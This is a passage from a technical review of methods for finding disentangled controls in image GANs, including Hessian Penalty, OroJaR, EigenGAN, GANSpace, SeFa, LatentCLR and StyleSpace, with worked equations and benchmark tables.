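Peebles and colleagues tested the Hessian Penalty on ProGAN, a forerunner of StyleGAN, with 12 codes and 128×128-pixel images. One dataset mixed 50,000 photographs of shoes with 50,000 line drawings of them. The others were CLEVR datasets of rendered scenes, each with about 10,000 images. CLEVR-Simple has one object and four factors, while CLEVR-Complex has two objects and ten factors. Wei and colleagues used the same set-up. The table gives perceptual path length (PPL), which measures smoothness, and FID, and lower is better for both.

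| Model | Shoes: PPL | FID | CLEVR-Simple: PPL | FID | CLEVR-Complex: PPL | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 3154.1 | 10.8 | 64.5 | 3.8 | 84.4 | 5.5 |
| InfoGAN | 2952.2 | 10.4 | 56.2 | 2.9 | 83.9 | 4.2 |
| Hessian Penalty from the start | 1301.3 | 21.2 | 45.7 | 25.0 | 73.1 | 21.1 |
| Hessian Penalty added to a trained GAN | 554.1 | 17.3 | 39.7 | 6.1 | 74.7 | 7.1 |
| OroJaR | 236.7 | 16.1 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 10.4 | 10.7 |

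Both penalties made the images change much more smoothly, but FID was worse than ProGAN's on all three datasets. Smoothness alone is weak evidence of disentanglement, and the Hessian Penalty does not guarantee smoothness. Peebles and colleagues point out that $G(z) = \beta z^3$ has a Hessian Penalty of zero because it has only one code, yet its output can change arbitrarily abruptly if $\beta$ is large enough.

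Wei and colleagues also report variation predictability, which measures how easily a network can predict which code changed. On CLEVR-Simple, ProGAN scored 27.2, the Hessian Penalty 71.3 and OroJaR 76.9. On CLEVR-Complex, they scored 25.5, 42.9 and 48.8 respectively. OroJaR's results may not come from the penalty alone, because Wei and colleagues also removed the normalisation and activation from the generator's first layer, a change they found helped disentanglement.

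The generated images show more directly whether each code has its own effect. With the Hessian Penalty, a single code switched shoe images between drawings and photographs, and larger positive values of that code changed the shoe's style. But on CLEVR-Complex, one code changed the colour of both objects, although their colours vary independently in the data. OroJaR separated the two objects' colours in the examples that Wei and colleagues show.

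Both penalties can also switch off surplus codes, which InfoGAN cannot easily do. A code with no effect has zero derivatives, so it adds nothing to either penalty. When scenes varied only in an object's position along one axis, the Hessian Penalty left just one of the 12 codes active. So the user doesn't need to know the exact number of factors in advance.

The result also depends on which layers the penalty covers. On dSprites at 64×64, a plain GAN had a variation predictability of 30.9%. Applying OroJaR to one layer raised this to between 35.0% and 50.2%, and applying it to the first four layers raised it to 54.7%.

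### EigenGAN: a few directions in each layer

He, Kan and Shan (2021), in *EigenGAN*, built a preference for perpendicular effects into the generator itself. Each of its six layers has six codes of its own, which control a small set of feature patterns:

$$\phi_i = U_i L_i z_i + \mu_i$$

The six columns of $U_i$ are the patterns for layer $i$, and a training penalty keeps them perpendicular and of unit length. The diagonal matrix $L_i$ sets the importance of each pattern, and $\mu_i$ is an offset. The generator transforms $\phi_i$ slightly and adds it to the layer's features, so changing one code changes how much of one pattern it adds. The generator also takes a separate noise vector at the start to supply whatever the patterns don't capture.

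For a generator with a single linear layer, He and colleagues proved that the maximum-likelihood solution finds the same directions as principal component analysis. GAN training on artificial data came close to this result. The cosine similarity between the learned directions and the principal components was about 0.9 to 1 for data with up to ten dimensions, but fell to between 0.7 and 0.85 when the model learned five or ten directions in 20-dimensional data.

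The proof also implies a weakness, since principal component analysis cannot separate two factors with equal variance because any rotation of them fits equally well. No such proof exists for a full generator, and its later layers may turn perpendicular patterns into overlapping changes in the image.

He and colleagues trained EigenGAN on photographs and anime portraits at 256×256. Layers near the input learned features such as pose and gender, and those near the output learned colours. They measured how much of the information about a labelled attribute each code contained. The table compares the best matches with those of SeFa, a method that finds directions after training.

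| Attribute | EigenGAN | SeFa |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 57% | 49% |
| Eyeglasses | 33% | 49% |
| Smiling | 55% | 52% |
| Black hair | 38% | 18% |

SeFa used a different generator, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the layered design. EigenGAN's gender code also contained 14% of the information about eyeglasses and 12% of that about smiling. The paper's main experiments do not measure FID, so the design's effect on image quality is unclear.

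The perpendicular patterns did matter, however. When He and colleagues removed them and added the codes directly to the features, the codes controlled only minor details and the noise vector controlled the rest.

EigenGAN assumes that each factor belongs to one layer. Ageing is a counterexample, because it changes face shape, skin texture and hair colour. Results also vary between runs. Gender and pose have separate codes in some runs and share one in others, and some runs produce no code for eyeglasses.

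*Towards Disentangling Latent Space for Unsupervised Semantic Face Editing* (2020) applied a related constraint to the weights of a StyleGAN2-type face generator. Making the weights perpendicular in the coarse layers was enough to improve the separation of attributes, but constraining the fine layers greatly reduced performance.

### "Where and What?": local and simple changes

The code for a fringe should affect the top of a face and leave the background alone. In *Where and What?*, Zhu and colleagues made this expectation part of the generator. For each code $c$, the generator learns a mask $\Pi$, built from soft rectangles with adjustable positions and sizes. It then applies the code only inside the mask:

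$$\mathrm{SC}(\Gamma, c) = \Gamma \odot (1-\Pi) + \hat\Gamma \odot \Pi$$

$\Gamma$ denotes the layer's original features, and $\hat\Gamma$ denotes those features after AdaIN applies the code. Later convolutions can still spread the change beyond the mask.

A second component, the perceptual simplicity loss, favours changes that a network can easily recognise. The program changes one code, generates images before and after, and has a network estimate all the codes from each image. Both estimates of the changed code must be correct, but for each of the other codes, only the average of the two estimates must be correct.

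Suppose an unchanged code is 0.5 and the two estimates are 0.3 and 0.7. Their average is correct, so the loss is zero. If the code had changed from 0.5 to 0.9, the same estimates would each be off by 0.2, and the loss would be $0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08$. Training therefore mainly makes the changed code easy to estimate.

Zhu and colleagues tested both components on CelebA at 128×128 and FFHQ at 512×512. They measured PPL, FID and traversal perceptual length (TPL), which adds up the visual change as each active code moves from −4 to 4. Lower scores are better on all three metrics.

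| Model | FID, CelebA | FID, FFHQ | TPL, CelebA | TPL, FFHQ | PPL, CelebA | PPL, FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN | 6.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 | 33.4 | 43.6 | 142.7 |
| With simplicity loss | 6.2 | 13.8 | 8.5 | 30.7 | 34.3 | 139.6 |
| With masks | 5.9 | 16.4 | 9.9 | 20.4 | 44.1 | 136.5 |
| With both | 6.0 | 13.5 | 8.1 | 18.7 | 38.9 | 120.1 |

On CelebA, the method improved TPL without affecting FID, but on FFHQ image quality fell. TPL assumes, like the loss, that pure factors change an image in simple ways, so the improvement in TPL is not independent evidence of disentanglement. A model can also get a low TPL by ignoring some factors. Among 1,800 VAEs trained on dSprites, the rank correlation between TPL and DCI was 0.44, rising to 0.72 when Zhu and colleagues excluded models with four or fewer active codes.

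On the shoe images, the method's PPL was 246.2, close to OroJaR's, and its FID of 9.7 was better than any in the earlier table. On CLEVR-Simple, PPL and FID were both 9.2, so greater smoothness again came with somewhat lower image quality. On 3DShapes, which has known factors, the average FactorVAE score was 0.92, compared with 0.84 for InfoGAN.

The masks work much better for a fringe or a smile than for head angle, because turning the head moves the hair, the face and its outline together. The learned masks for head angle cover most of the image, so the generator can still represent pose, but masks that large hardly limit what else the code can change, such as the lighting. On dSprites, where a shape can appear almost anywhere, adding masks lowered the average FactorVAE score from 0.84 to 0.81.

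### Later penalties

A model can reduce the Hessian Penalty without separating anything, by shrinking its features or, in an autoencoder, stretching its codes. For $G = x^2 + xy$, doubling the scale of both codes gives the same images but divides the penalty by 16. Peebles and colleagues avoided shrinking features by placing the penalty after normalisation layers. In *Tripod*, Hsu and colleagues corrected for both kinds of scaling in 2024:

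$$\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}(H_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j)^2}{\sum_{i,j}(H_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j)^2}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the spread of code $i$. If both codes start with a spread of 1, the example gives $2/6 = 1/3$ before and after the change of scale. Across four datasets, removing this term from the autoencoder lowered the DCI disentanglement score from 0.64 to 0.56. With the term, each training step took about 2.5 times as long.

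Hsu and colleagues preferred second derivatives to OroJaR's condition because changes to an image with many dimensions are trivially close to perpendicular. This is true of random changes, which have a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.005 in a 128×128 colour image. But rotating the codes mixes their effects, so the resulting changes are not random. If hair colour affects the pixels twice as strongly as pose, and the two effects are perpendicular, a 45° rotation produces codes whose effects have a cosine similarity of 0.6 at any resolution. The objection is therefore weaker for entanglement caused by rotation, which is the kind OroJaR most needs to detect.

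*From Core to Detail* (2026) uses a penalty that is zero when the changes are perpendicular and does not depend on their size. For a normalizing flow, it equals

$$\sum_i \log \|J_i\| - \log |\det J|,$$

where $J_i$ is the change caused by code $i$. For the two-pixel image $(x+y, y)$, the changes have lengths 1 and $\sqrt2$ and the determinant is 1, so the penalty is $\ln\sqrt2 \approx 0.35$. Doubling the effect of either code would leave it unchanged.

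Simon and colleagues cite OroJaR as a method that their 2026 identifiability theorem helps justify. However, the theorem requires exactly perpendicular changes in the final image, while OroJaR only encourages them in intermediate layers. The theorem also requires the conditions on the factors given earlier.

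## Finding controls in a generator that is already trained

Penalties such as OroJaR require someone to train a GAN with them, and image quality often suffers. Few users can afford to train a large model for this purpose. BigGAN, for example, is a very large GAN that generates images of any ImageNet class the user chooses. From 2020 on, several groups instead left the generator's weights alone and searched its latent space for directions with a recognisable effect. The edit itself is simple:

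$$\mathrm{edit}(G(z)) = G(z + \alpha n),$$

where $n$ is a direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ sets how far the code moves along it.

Choosing $n$ is hard because most directions in a space of 512 numbers change many things at once. Earlier methods used labels to find useful directions. InterFaceGAN, for instance, uses a classifier to label generated faces, then takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary between faces with glasses and faces without. The unsupervised methods search without labels, but a person has to look at the results and name them.

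### A network that recognises each direction

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, assumed that directions are easier to interpret when their effects are easy to tell apart. Their method trains a matrix $A$, whose $K$ columns are the directions, together with a second network $R$, the reconstructor. At each step the program draws a code $z$, a direction number $k$ and a distance $\varepsilon$ between −6 and 6. It generates one image from $z$ and another from $z$ moved by $\varepsilon$ along column $k$. The reconstructor receives both images and predicts the direction and the distance:

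$$\min_{A,R}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\big[L_{cl}(k,\hat k) + \lambda L_r(\varepsilon,\hat\varepsilon)\big]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy of the predicted direction $\hat k$, and the second is the absolute error in the predicted distance $\hat\varepsilon$, weighted by $\lambda = 0.25$. With 120 directions, random guessing gives a first term of $\ln 120 \approx 4.79$. If the reconstructor gives the correct direction a probability of 0.5 and predicts a distance of 2 instead of 3, the loss is $0.69 + 0.25 = 0.94$. Training improves the reconstructor and turns the columns of $A$ towards directions that the reconstructor can classify more easily.

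Voynov and Babenko fixed the length of each column at 1, because a very long column would push every code to the same distant region, where all images look alike and the direction is trivial to recognise but useless. In some experiments they also made the columns perpendicular. Predicting the distance prevents a similar collapse, in which any step along a direction leads to one fixed image.

They tested the method on four generators: small GANs for MNIST digits (32×32) and anime faces (64×64), ProGAN for celebrity faces (1024×1024), and BigGAN (128×128). Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision judged each direction. A direction counted as interpretable if it worked consistently across images and affected a single, easily interpreted factor. The table gives the reconstructor's accuracy and the share of positive judgements for random directions, directions that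 change a single number in the latent code, and learned directions.

| Images | Accuracy: random | Single numbers | Learned | Interpretable: random | Single numbers | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Anime faces | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| BigGAN | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

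Learning the directions helped greatly on the two sets of small images. On high-resolution faces it raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.90, but people found the learned directions hardly more interpretable than random ones. In BigGAN, changing individual numbers in the code worked nearly as well as using the learned directions. The learned directions were more varied, however. Of the interpretable ones, 45% changed geometry, 20% colour and 35% texture, whereas the interpretable random directions mostly zoomed the image.

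A direction can be easy to recognise without having a clear meaning. With 15 directions in BigGAN, recognition accuracy was 0.99 but the interpretability score was 0.30. With 90 directions, accuracy fell to 0.90 and interpretability rose to 0.75. Voynov and Babenko suggest that the directions in a small set are too easy to tell apart, so training puts little pressure on them to separate the factors. The loss also allows directions that each change several factors, because these can still be easy to tell apart. ST-GAN's masking loss allows such mixtures too.

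One of the BigGAN directions removed the background. Moving along it turned the surroundings white and left the object in place. Voynov and Babenko used it to make training data for saliency detection, the task of marking the main object in a photograph:

1. Generate an image, move its code along the background direction and generate a second image.
2. Mark every pixel whose average brightness in the second image is below 0.95 (where 1 is white) as part of the object.
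3. Discard masks that cover less than 5% or more than 50% of the image.
4. Train a segmentation network on the original images and their masks.

The network's mean absolute error was 0.099 on ECSSD, a standard set of photographs with reference masks. This was competitive with other methods that used the same amount of supervision. The method needs no boxes or hand-drawn masks for training, but BigGAN was trained with ImageNet's class labels, and the method used a classifier trained on ImageNet to choose which classes to generate. Voynov and Babenko therefore call this application weakly supervised.

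### GANSpace: where the codes vary most

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, replaced the learned reconstructor with principal component analysis. For StyleGAN, the program draws a million random codes, passes them through the mapping network and computes the principal components of the resulting vectors $w$. The first component is the direction in which $w$ varies most, the second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. With the components as the columns of a matrix $V$, an edit is

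$$w' = w + Vx,$$

where each entry of $x$ acts as a slider. The computation took about two minutes.

BigGAN has no $\mathcal{W}$ space, and its input distribution looks the same in every direction, so the components of $z$ itself would mean nothing. Härkönen and colleagues computed them from the features of an early layer instead. For each component, they then found the direction $u$ in the input space that best predicts the input codes $z_j$ from their coordinates $x_j$ along that component:

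$$u = \arg\min_u \sum_j \|u\,x_j - z_j\|^2 = \frac{\sum_j x_j z_j}{\sum_j x_j^2}$$

The second step that made GANSpace useful was applying a component to only some of the generator's layers. In StyleGAN2's faces, the second component turned the head and also changed the apparent gender. When applied only to the first three layers, it mostly just turned the head. Another component, limited to two of the middle layers, changed only hair colour. The user finds which layers to use by trial and error with sliders.

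The components have a clear order. In every model that Härkönen and colleagues examined, large changes in viewpoint and layout occurred only in about the first 20 components. In the face model, the first 100 of 512 components accounted for 85% of the variance. The coordinates were also nearly independent. The mutual information between any two was at most 0.3 bits, while each had an entropy of 6.9 to 8.7 bits.

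The impossibility theorem shows that independence alone does not give the components meaning. Härkönen and colleagues also found that the coordinates' distributions are close to Gaussian, so if they were rescaled to equal variance, almost any rotation of them would be nearly as independent. GANSpace's choice of directions depends on differences in variance. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) found that GANSpace's edits were varied and high-quality but often highly entangled. They found that independent component analysis, which uses departures from a Gaussian shape, gave better separated edits.

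### SeFa: directions from the weights

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, needed neither samples nor training. Their method, SeFa (short for semantic factorization), uses the fact that the generator's first operation on a code is linear, $y = Az + b$. Moving the code by $\alpha n$ therefore changes the result by the same amount for every image:

$$y' = A(z + \alpha n) + b = y + \alpha A n$$

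If $An$ is zero, the direction has no effect. SeFa looks for the unit directions with the largest effect, $\|An\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the length at 1, gives

$$A^\top A\, n = \lambda n.$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ equals $\|An\|^2$, the strength of its direction.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the calculation:

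$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^\top A = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $(1,1)$ by $A^\top A$ gives $(9,9)$, and multiplying $(1,-1)$ gives $(1,-1)$. The two directions therefore have strengths 9 and 1, and SeFa would rank $(1,1)$ first. A step of length 1 moves the output by 3 along $(1,1)$ and by 1 along $(1,-1)$. Raising only the first input by 1 changes the output by $(2,1)$, which has a squared length of 5 and combines both effects.

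For StyleGAN, $A$ is the transformation from $w$ to the styles. To cover several layers, the program stacks their matrices into one. The calculation takes less than a second. *OptGAN* (2022) points out that SeFa is approximately principal component analysis of the weights, whereas GANSpace applies the same analysis to the codes.

A direction that strongly affects the first operation may not change the image in a meaningful way, because every later layer is nonlinear. Ten annotators examined the top 50 directions for each group of layers in several models. For cars, they counted 10 directions in the bottom layers, 16 to 22 in the middle layers and 22 to 34 in the top layers, depending on whether they were asked about obvious or meaningful changes. Even by the higher counts, many of the 50 directions in each group were not useful controls.

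### LatentCLR: the same change in every image

In Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), *LatentCLR*, the aim is again to find directions that are easy to distinguish, but without a reconstructor. The program applies each of $K$ edits to a batch of $N$ codes and records how the features in one of the generator's layers change. Let $f_i^k$ be the change that edit $k$ causes in image $i$. The loss for that image and edit is

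$$\ell_i^k = -\log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(f_i^k, f_j^k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{l \neq k} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(f_i^k, f_j^l)/\tau)},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a temperature. The numerator is large when an edit changes different images in the same way. The denominator is small when different edits have different effects.

With two images and two edits, the numerator has one term and the denominator has two. If all similarities are equal, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If $\tau = 0.5$ and the similarity is 0.9 for the same edit and 0.1 for different edits, the loss falls to $-(1.8 - 0.2 - \ln 2) \approx -0.91$.

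The direction can also depend on the starting image. Yüksel and colleagues tried using the same direction for every image, computing it as a linear function of the image's latent code, and computing it with a small neural network. With the neural network, they found three different kinds of smile in face images.

Yüksel and colleagues trained 32 directions on BigGAN at 512×512 pixels, using only images of the bulbul, a songbird. Some of these directions also worked on other classes. The one that removed the bird's background also removed a teapot's, and one that made the bird sit on its branch made a bulldog sit or stand. They report that participants in a survey of 100 people found 82% of the directions semantically meaningful, counting both "Yes" and "Maybe" answers. Participants answered "Yes" for an average of 14.37 directions, or 45% of the 32.

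### StyleSpace: one channel at a time

Each number in $w$ affects whole layers of StyleGAN2. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) examined the styles computed from $w$, each of which controls a single feature map. A 1024×1024 model has 9,088 style channels, of which 6,048 act on feature maps and the rest on the conversion to colours.

To compare the spaces, Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and used classifiers to label 31 attributes. On DCI Disentanglement, where 1 means that every number captures at most one attribute, $\mathcal{Z}$ scored 0.31, $\mathcal{W}$ 0.54 and the style channels 0.75. On the reverse measure, how far a single number captures each attribute, they scored 0.21, 0.57 and 0.87. Few disentanglement studies provide such measurements for a generator trained on real photographs at full resolution.

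Many style channels also act mainly on one region of the image, which allows region-specific edits. For each channel, Wu and colleagues computed which pixels would change most and compared them with regions identified by a segmentation network, such as hair, mouth or clothes. They repeated this for 1,000 images and kept the channels that consistently affected the same region. This left 1,871 of the 6,048 feature-map channels in the face model, 913 channels in a car model at 512×384 and 421 in a bedroom model at 128×128. Separate channels for the ear controlled its visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring.

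To find a channel for a chosen attribute, the user supplies 10 to 30 example images. The program measures how many standard deviations each channel's value in each example lies from its average over all images, then divides the mean of these differences by their spread. If a channel's value in pictures of grey-haired people averages 3 standard deviations above its overall average, with a spread of 0.5, the channel scores 6. A channel with a mean of 1 and a spread of 2 scores 0.5.

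Both searches need supervision to name the controls, although the generator and its channels are unsupervised. This supervision comes from a segmentation network trained on labelled images for the regions, and from examples or a classifier for the attributes.

### Measurements and chosen pictures

All these methods come with striking pictures of edited faces, cars and buildings, but the measurements cover much less. The table separates what was shown in pictures from what was measured for the main high-resolution experiments and for BigGAN.

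| Method | Measured | Shown in selected pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Voynov and Babenko | Human judgements of directions for faces (1024) and BigGAN (128), saliency error | Individual edits |
| GANSpace | Variance and independence of the components for faces | All edits of faces, cars, cats, landscapes and BigGAN images, and all comparisons with supervised methods |
| SeFa | Attribute changes in faces (1024), counts of useful directions for cars, cats, churches and streets | Rotation and shape of cars, edits of BigGAN images |
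| LatentCLR | Smile, age and lipstick in faces, survey on BigGAN birds (512) | Transfer between classes, edits of cars, bedrooms and churches |
| StyleSpace | Separation of attributes in faces (1024), side effects of three edits, counts of local channels | Individual edits of faces, cars and bedrooms |

For cars and scenes, the reported numbers are mostly counts of directions or channels, which don't measure how much else in the image changes when a user rotates a car or turns on a lamp. The evidence for faces is better because classifiers exist for facial attributes.

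The differences between methods were often modest in direct comparisons. Shen and Zhou measured how strongly an edit changed its intended attribute on StyleGAN faces and obtained 0.38 for SeFa and 0.33 for GANSpace. In a survey, respondents preferred SeFa's edit in 59% of answers. Yüksel and colleagues found that LatentCLR, GANSpace and SeFa all raised the average smile score from 0.74 to between 0.89 and 0.99. When used to remove a smile, GANSpace lowered the score to 0.05 and LatentCLR to 0.11, but SeFa lowered it only to 0.50.

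Wu and colleagues changed gender, grey hair and lipstick by equal amounts with single style channels, GANSpace and InterFaceGAN, and averaged the changes each method caused in all other attributes. Single style channels caused the smallest changes for all three edits, at every strength tested.

### Turning directions into an encoder

Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, asked whether directions found afterwards could replace training for disentanglement. They tested this with rendered datasets, where the true factors are known:

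1. Train an ordinary StyleGAN2.
2. Find ten perpendicular directions in $\mathcal{W}$ and collect them in a matrix $N$.
3. Generate 500,000 images and describe each by its ten coordinates, $wN$.
4. Train an encoder to predict these coordinates from the image, and apply it to the real images.

The experiments used GANSpace, SeFa, Voynov and Babenko's method, and a new method called DeepSpectral, which resembles SeFa but measures the effect of a small step on a deeper layer. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the mutual information gap (MIG). Images were 128×128 for Isaac3D and 64×64 for the other datasets.

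| Method | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 0.143 ± 0.029 | 0.188 ± 0.070 | 0.160 ± 0.022 | 0.190 ± 0.01 |
| SeFa | 0.137 ± 0.017 | 0.216 ± 0.073 | 0.198 ± 0.030 | 0.448 ± 0.005 |
| DeepSpectral | 0.098 ± 0.058 | 0.398 ± 0.086 | 0.155 ± 0.053 | 0.352 ± 0.07 |
| Voynov and Babenko | 0.107 ± 0.050 | 0.160 ± 0.061 | 0.073 ± 0.039 | 0.140 ± 0.043 |

Khrulkov and colleagues found these results competitive with those of the VAEs that Locatello and colleagues had trained, and usually less variable between runs. GANSpace had a higher average on Cars3D than any VAE method. For the other datasets, they had to reconstruct the VAE scores from published plots, so those comparisons are approximate.

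On Isaac3D, SeFa scored 0.448, higher than the 0.404 of the small Info-StyleGAN, which Nie and colleagues had trained with an extra loss to separate factors. Khrulkov and colleagues conclude that such losses may be unnecessary. The evidence is thin because they trained only one GAN on Isaac3D, so the small deviation of 0.005 reflects different encoders and doesn't measure how much the score would change with a second GAN. Semi-StyleGAN, trained with a few labels, had scored far higher, although at a higher resolution.

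The approach avoids tuning the weight of a disentanglement loss, but the user still has to choose a method. SeFa was best on Isaac3D and MPI3D, DeepSpectral on Shapes3D and GANSpace on Cars3D, and the scores on Isaac3D ranged from 0.140 to 0.448. Choosing the best method required labels. Khrulkov and colleagues also tried their own implementation of the Hessian Penalty to find directions, but the results were not convincing.

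These scores are somewhat closer to evidence of control than encoder scores usually are. Because the directions are perpendicular, a step along one changes only that direction's coordinate, and the encoder learns to predict those coordinates. But MIG does not penalise a coordinate that encodes several factors, so a step could still change more than one factor.

### Someone has to look at every direction

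The search produces a list of unnamed directions. A person has to generate images along each one, decide what it changes and often try several ranges of layers. Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022), in *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, applied Voynov and Babenko's method to a GAN and a VAE trained on 246,016 chest CT slices. They found eight recurring directions, including body width, rotation and position along the spine, but inspecting up to 100 directions took a long time. Medical images may also need a radiologist to inspect them. In this study, the first author named the directions without any training in reading medical images.

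Automatic scores were not very useful. The reconstructor was more accurate for the VAE than for the GAN in every set-up, although the VAE's images were much worse (an FID of 93.9, compared with 33.4 for the GAN).

One reply is to arrange the images so that people can see the available changes at a glance. Vali and Bäckström (2024), in *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization*, fit a long chain of connected line segments to the codes. Ordinary vector quantisation represents a distribution by a set of points and assigns each code to the nearest. Vali and Bäckström instead assign each code $x$ to the nearest of several points drawn at random on the segments between consecutive corners $c_j$ and $c_{j+1}$, and reduce the squared distance

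$$\|x - (1-\lambda)c_j - \lambda c_{j+1}\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training starts with four corners and repeatedly doubles their number, up to 4,096. Neighbouring corners end up close together in the latent space, so their images are alike. If two consecutive faces differ only in the angle of the head, the segment between them is a candidate for a rotation control. The segments need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the space has dimensions.

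Twenty people ranked the edits from four methods on StyleGAN2 faces. They preferred the new method's edits for smile, hair colour, age, baldness and race. The new method was about level with SeFa for gender and with GANSpace for rotation. Vali and Bäckström also moved 1,000 faces along each direction, tracked seven attributes with classifiers and computed how strongly each attribute followed the movement. The table shows the intended attribute's share of the total. A dash means the method had no direction for that attribute.

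| Direction | GANSpace | SeFa | LatentCLR | Space-filling method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.63 | 0.74 | – | 0.87 |
| Age | – | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Smile | 0.005 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Race | – | 0.37 | – | 0.52 |
| Head turn | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

GANSpace's "smile" direction followed age (0.53) far more than smiling, which seems to contradict Yüksel and colleagues' result. The difference may come from how far Vali and Bäckström moved along the direction, since a smile can be complete after a few steps while the face continues to age. They took 20 steps each way, and their face-recognition score for this direction fell from 0.94 near the starting image to 0.29 at the far end.

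The method reduces the work of inspection, but the user may still have a lot to inspect. Vali and Bäckström found rotation with a curve of four corners, but the directions for smile, hair colour, make-up and baldness came from the curve with 4,096. The user must also search for the right layers.

Georgopoulos and colleagues let people name groups of images instead. They cluster the features in one layer of the generator, then train a small network for each cluster that turns random noise into codes belonging to it. Once a person has named each cluster, the program can generate new faces of that kind directly. Clustering the first layer of a face model into two groups separated men from women, and clustering a later layer within the women's group produced a cluster of blond women. Clusters can also entangle attributes, such as hair tone with a particular background.

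### Effects that leak and biases that carry over

Age and glasses are the best-known example of attributes that change together when one is edited. When Shen and Zhou looked for SeFa's glasses direction in ProGAN faces, the closest match was the direction they had already identified as gender. It raised the gender score by 0.55, the age score by 0.46 and the glasses score by only 0.09. They attribute the link with age to a correlation in the training photographs.

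Even with labels, a control for one attribute can change others. Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, found that most faces labelled as having glasses were of older men, while most without glasses were of young women. InterFaceGAN's boundary therefore separated the groups partly by age and gender. To correct this, they pick about the same number of faces for each combination of attributes before looking for the direction. The table shows how large the changes are when each method adds glasses to ProGAN faces.

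| Method | Glasses | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| InterFaceGAN, with the other directions subtracted | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Balanced sample | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Balancing kept most of the intended effect and removed most of the leak. In StyleGAN's $\mathcal{W}$ space at full resolution, InterFaceGAN already leaked little, so balancing did not clearly help. Balancing requires labels for every attribute that might leak, and Doubinsky and colleagues generated a million faces to find enough examples of the rare attribute combinations.

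Härkönen and colleagues describe more cases where an edit also changed something else, probably because of the training photographs. Making a car sportier put it on an open road, and making it more family-friendly moved it to woods or city streets. Turning a dog often opened its mouth. Some combinations of attributes were unavailable. Adding wrinkles had no significant effect on a child's face, and adding lipstick had little or no effect on male faces. The face model had no control for moving the head sideways, because the FFHQ photographs are all aligned.

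*On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (2019) learned directions in BigGAN for simple changes such as zoom and brightness. The range of possible edits also reflected the training data. The more a property varied in the training images, the further an edit could shift it, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.60. Härkönen and colleagues reply that their method at least exposes such biases, which would otherwise be hard to find.

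### Curved paths

Another explanation for leaks is that a straight line is the wrong shape. If the latent space is warped, a direction that turns the head near one code may do something else further away. WarpedGANSpace, as *ContraCLIP* (2022) describes it, replaces each direction with a function of the code,

$$f(z) = \sum_i \Big(e^{-\gamma_i\|z - q_i\|^2} - e^{-\gamma_i\|z + q_i\|^2}\Big),$$

and moves the code along the gradient of $f$. Training adjusts the points $q_i$ and the widths $\gamma_i$ so that a network can tell the paths apart, as in Voynov and Babenko's method. With a single point $q$, the gradient at the origin is $4\gamma q\,e^{-\gamma\|q\|^2}$, so the path there heads straight for $q$. Elsewhere it points in other directions, which lets the path bend.

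*Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021) presents evidence that StyleGAN2's $\mathcal{W}$ space is warped, and computes a separate set of directions at each code. In its examples, these directions kept faces intact over long distances at which GANSpace and SeFa often produced broken images. Recomputing the direction along the way made broken images even rarer. *3D GANs and Latent Space* (2023) lists a related method that follows curved paths to keep changes in different features perpendicular.

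Curved paths are not better in every case. For zoom in BigGAN, *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* found that straight paths fell short of the requested change but kept the images more realistic than curved ones did. A person also has to name each curved path and follow it from several starting codes to see whether its effect is the same.

### Wanted factors may be missing

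Doubinsky and colleagues object that people name the directions only after they are found, so the one they want may not be among them. SeFa, for example, finds no direction for glasses, which Shen and Zhou explain by saying that glasses change the image too little to rank among the strongest directions. GANSpace is also biased toward large variations. Voynov and Babenko found duplicates in large sets of directions, as did Yüksel and colleagues, so searching for more directions helps only up to a point.

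The impossibility theorem suggests that no refinement can remove this uncertainty in general. Defenders of unsupervised search usually argue that it also finds changes nobody would have thought to label. Background removal in BigGAN is the clearest example, and Shen and Zhou found directions for hair styles that do not fit a yes-or-no label.

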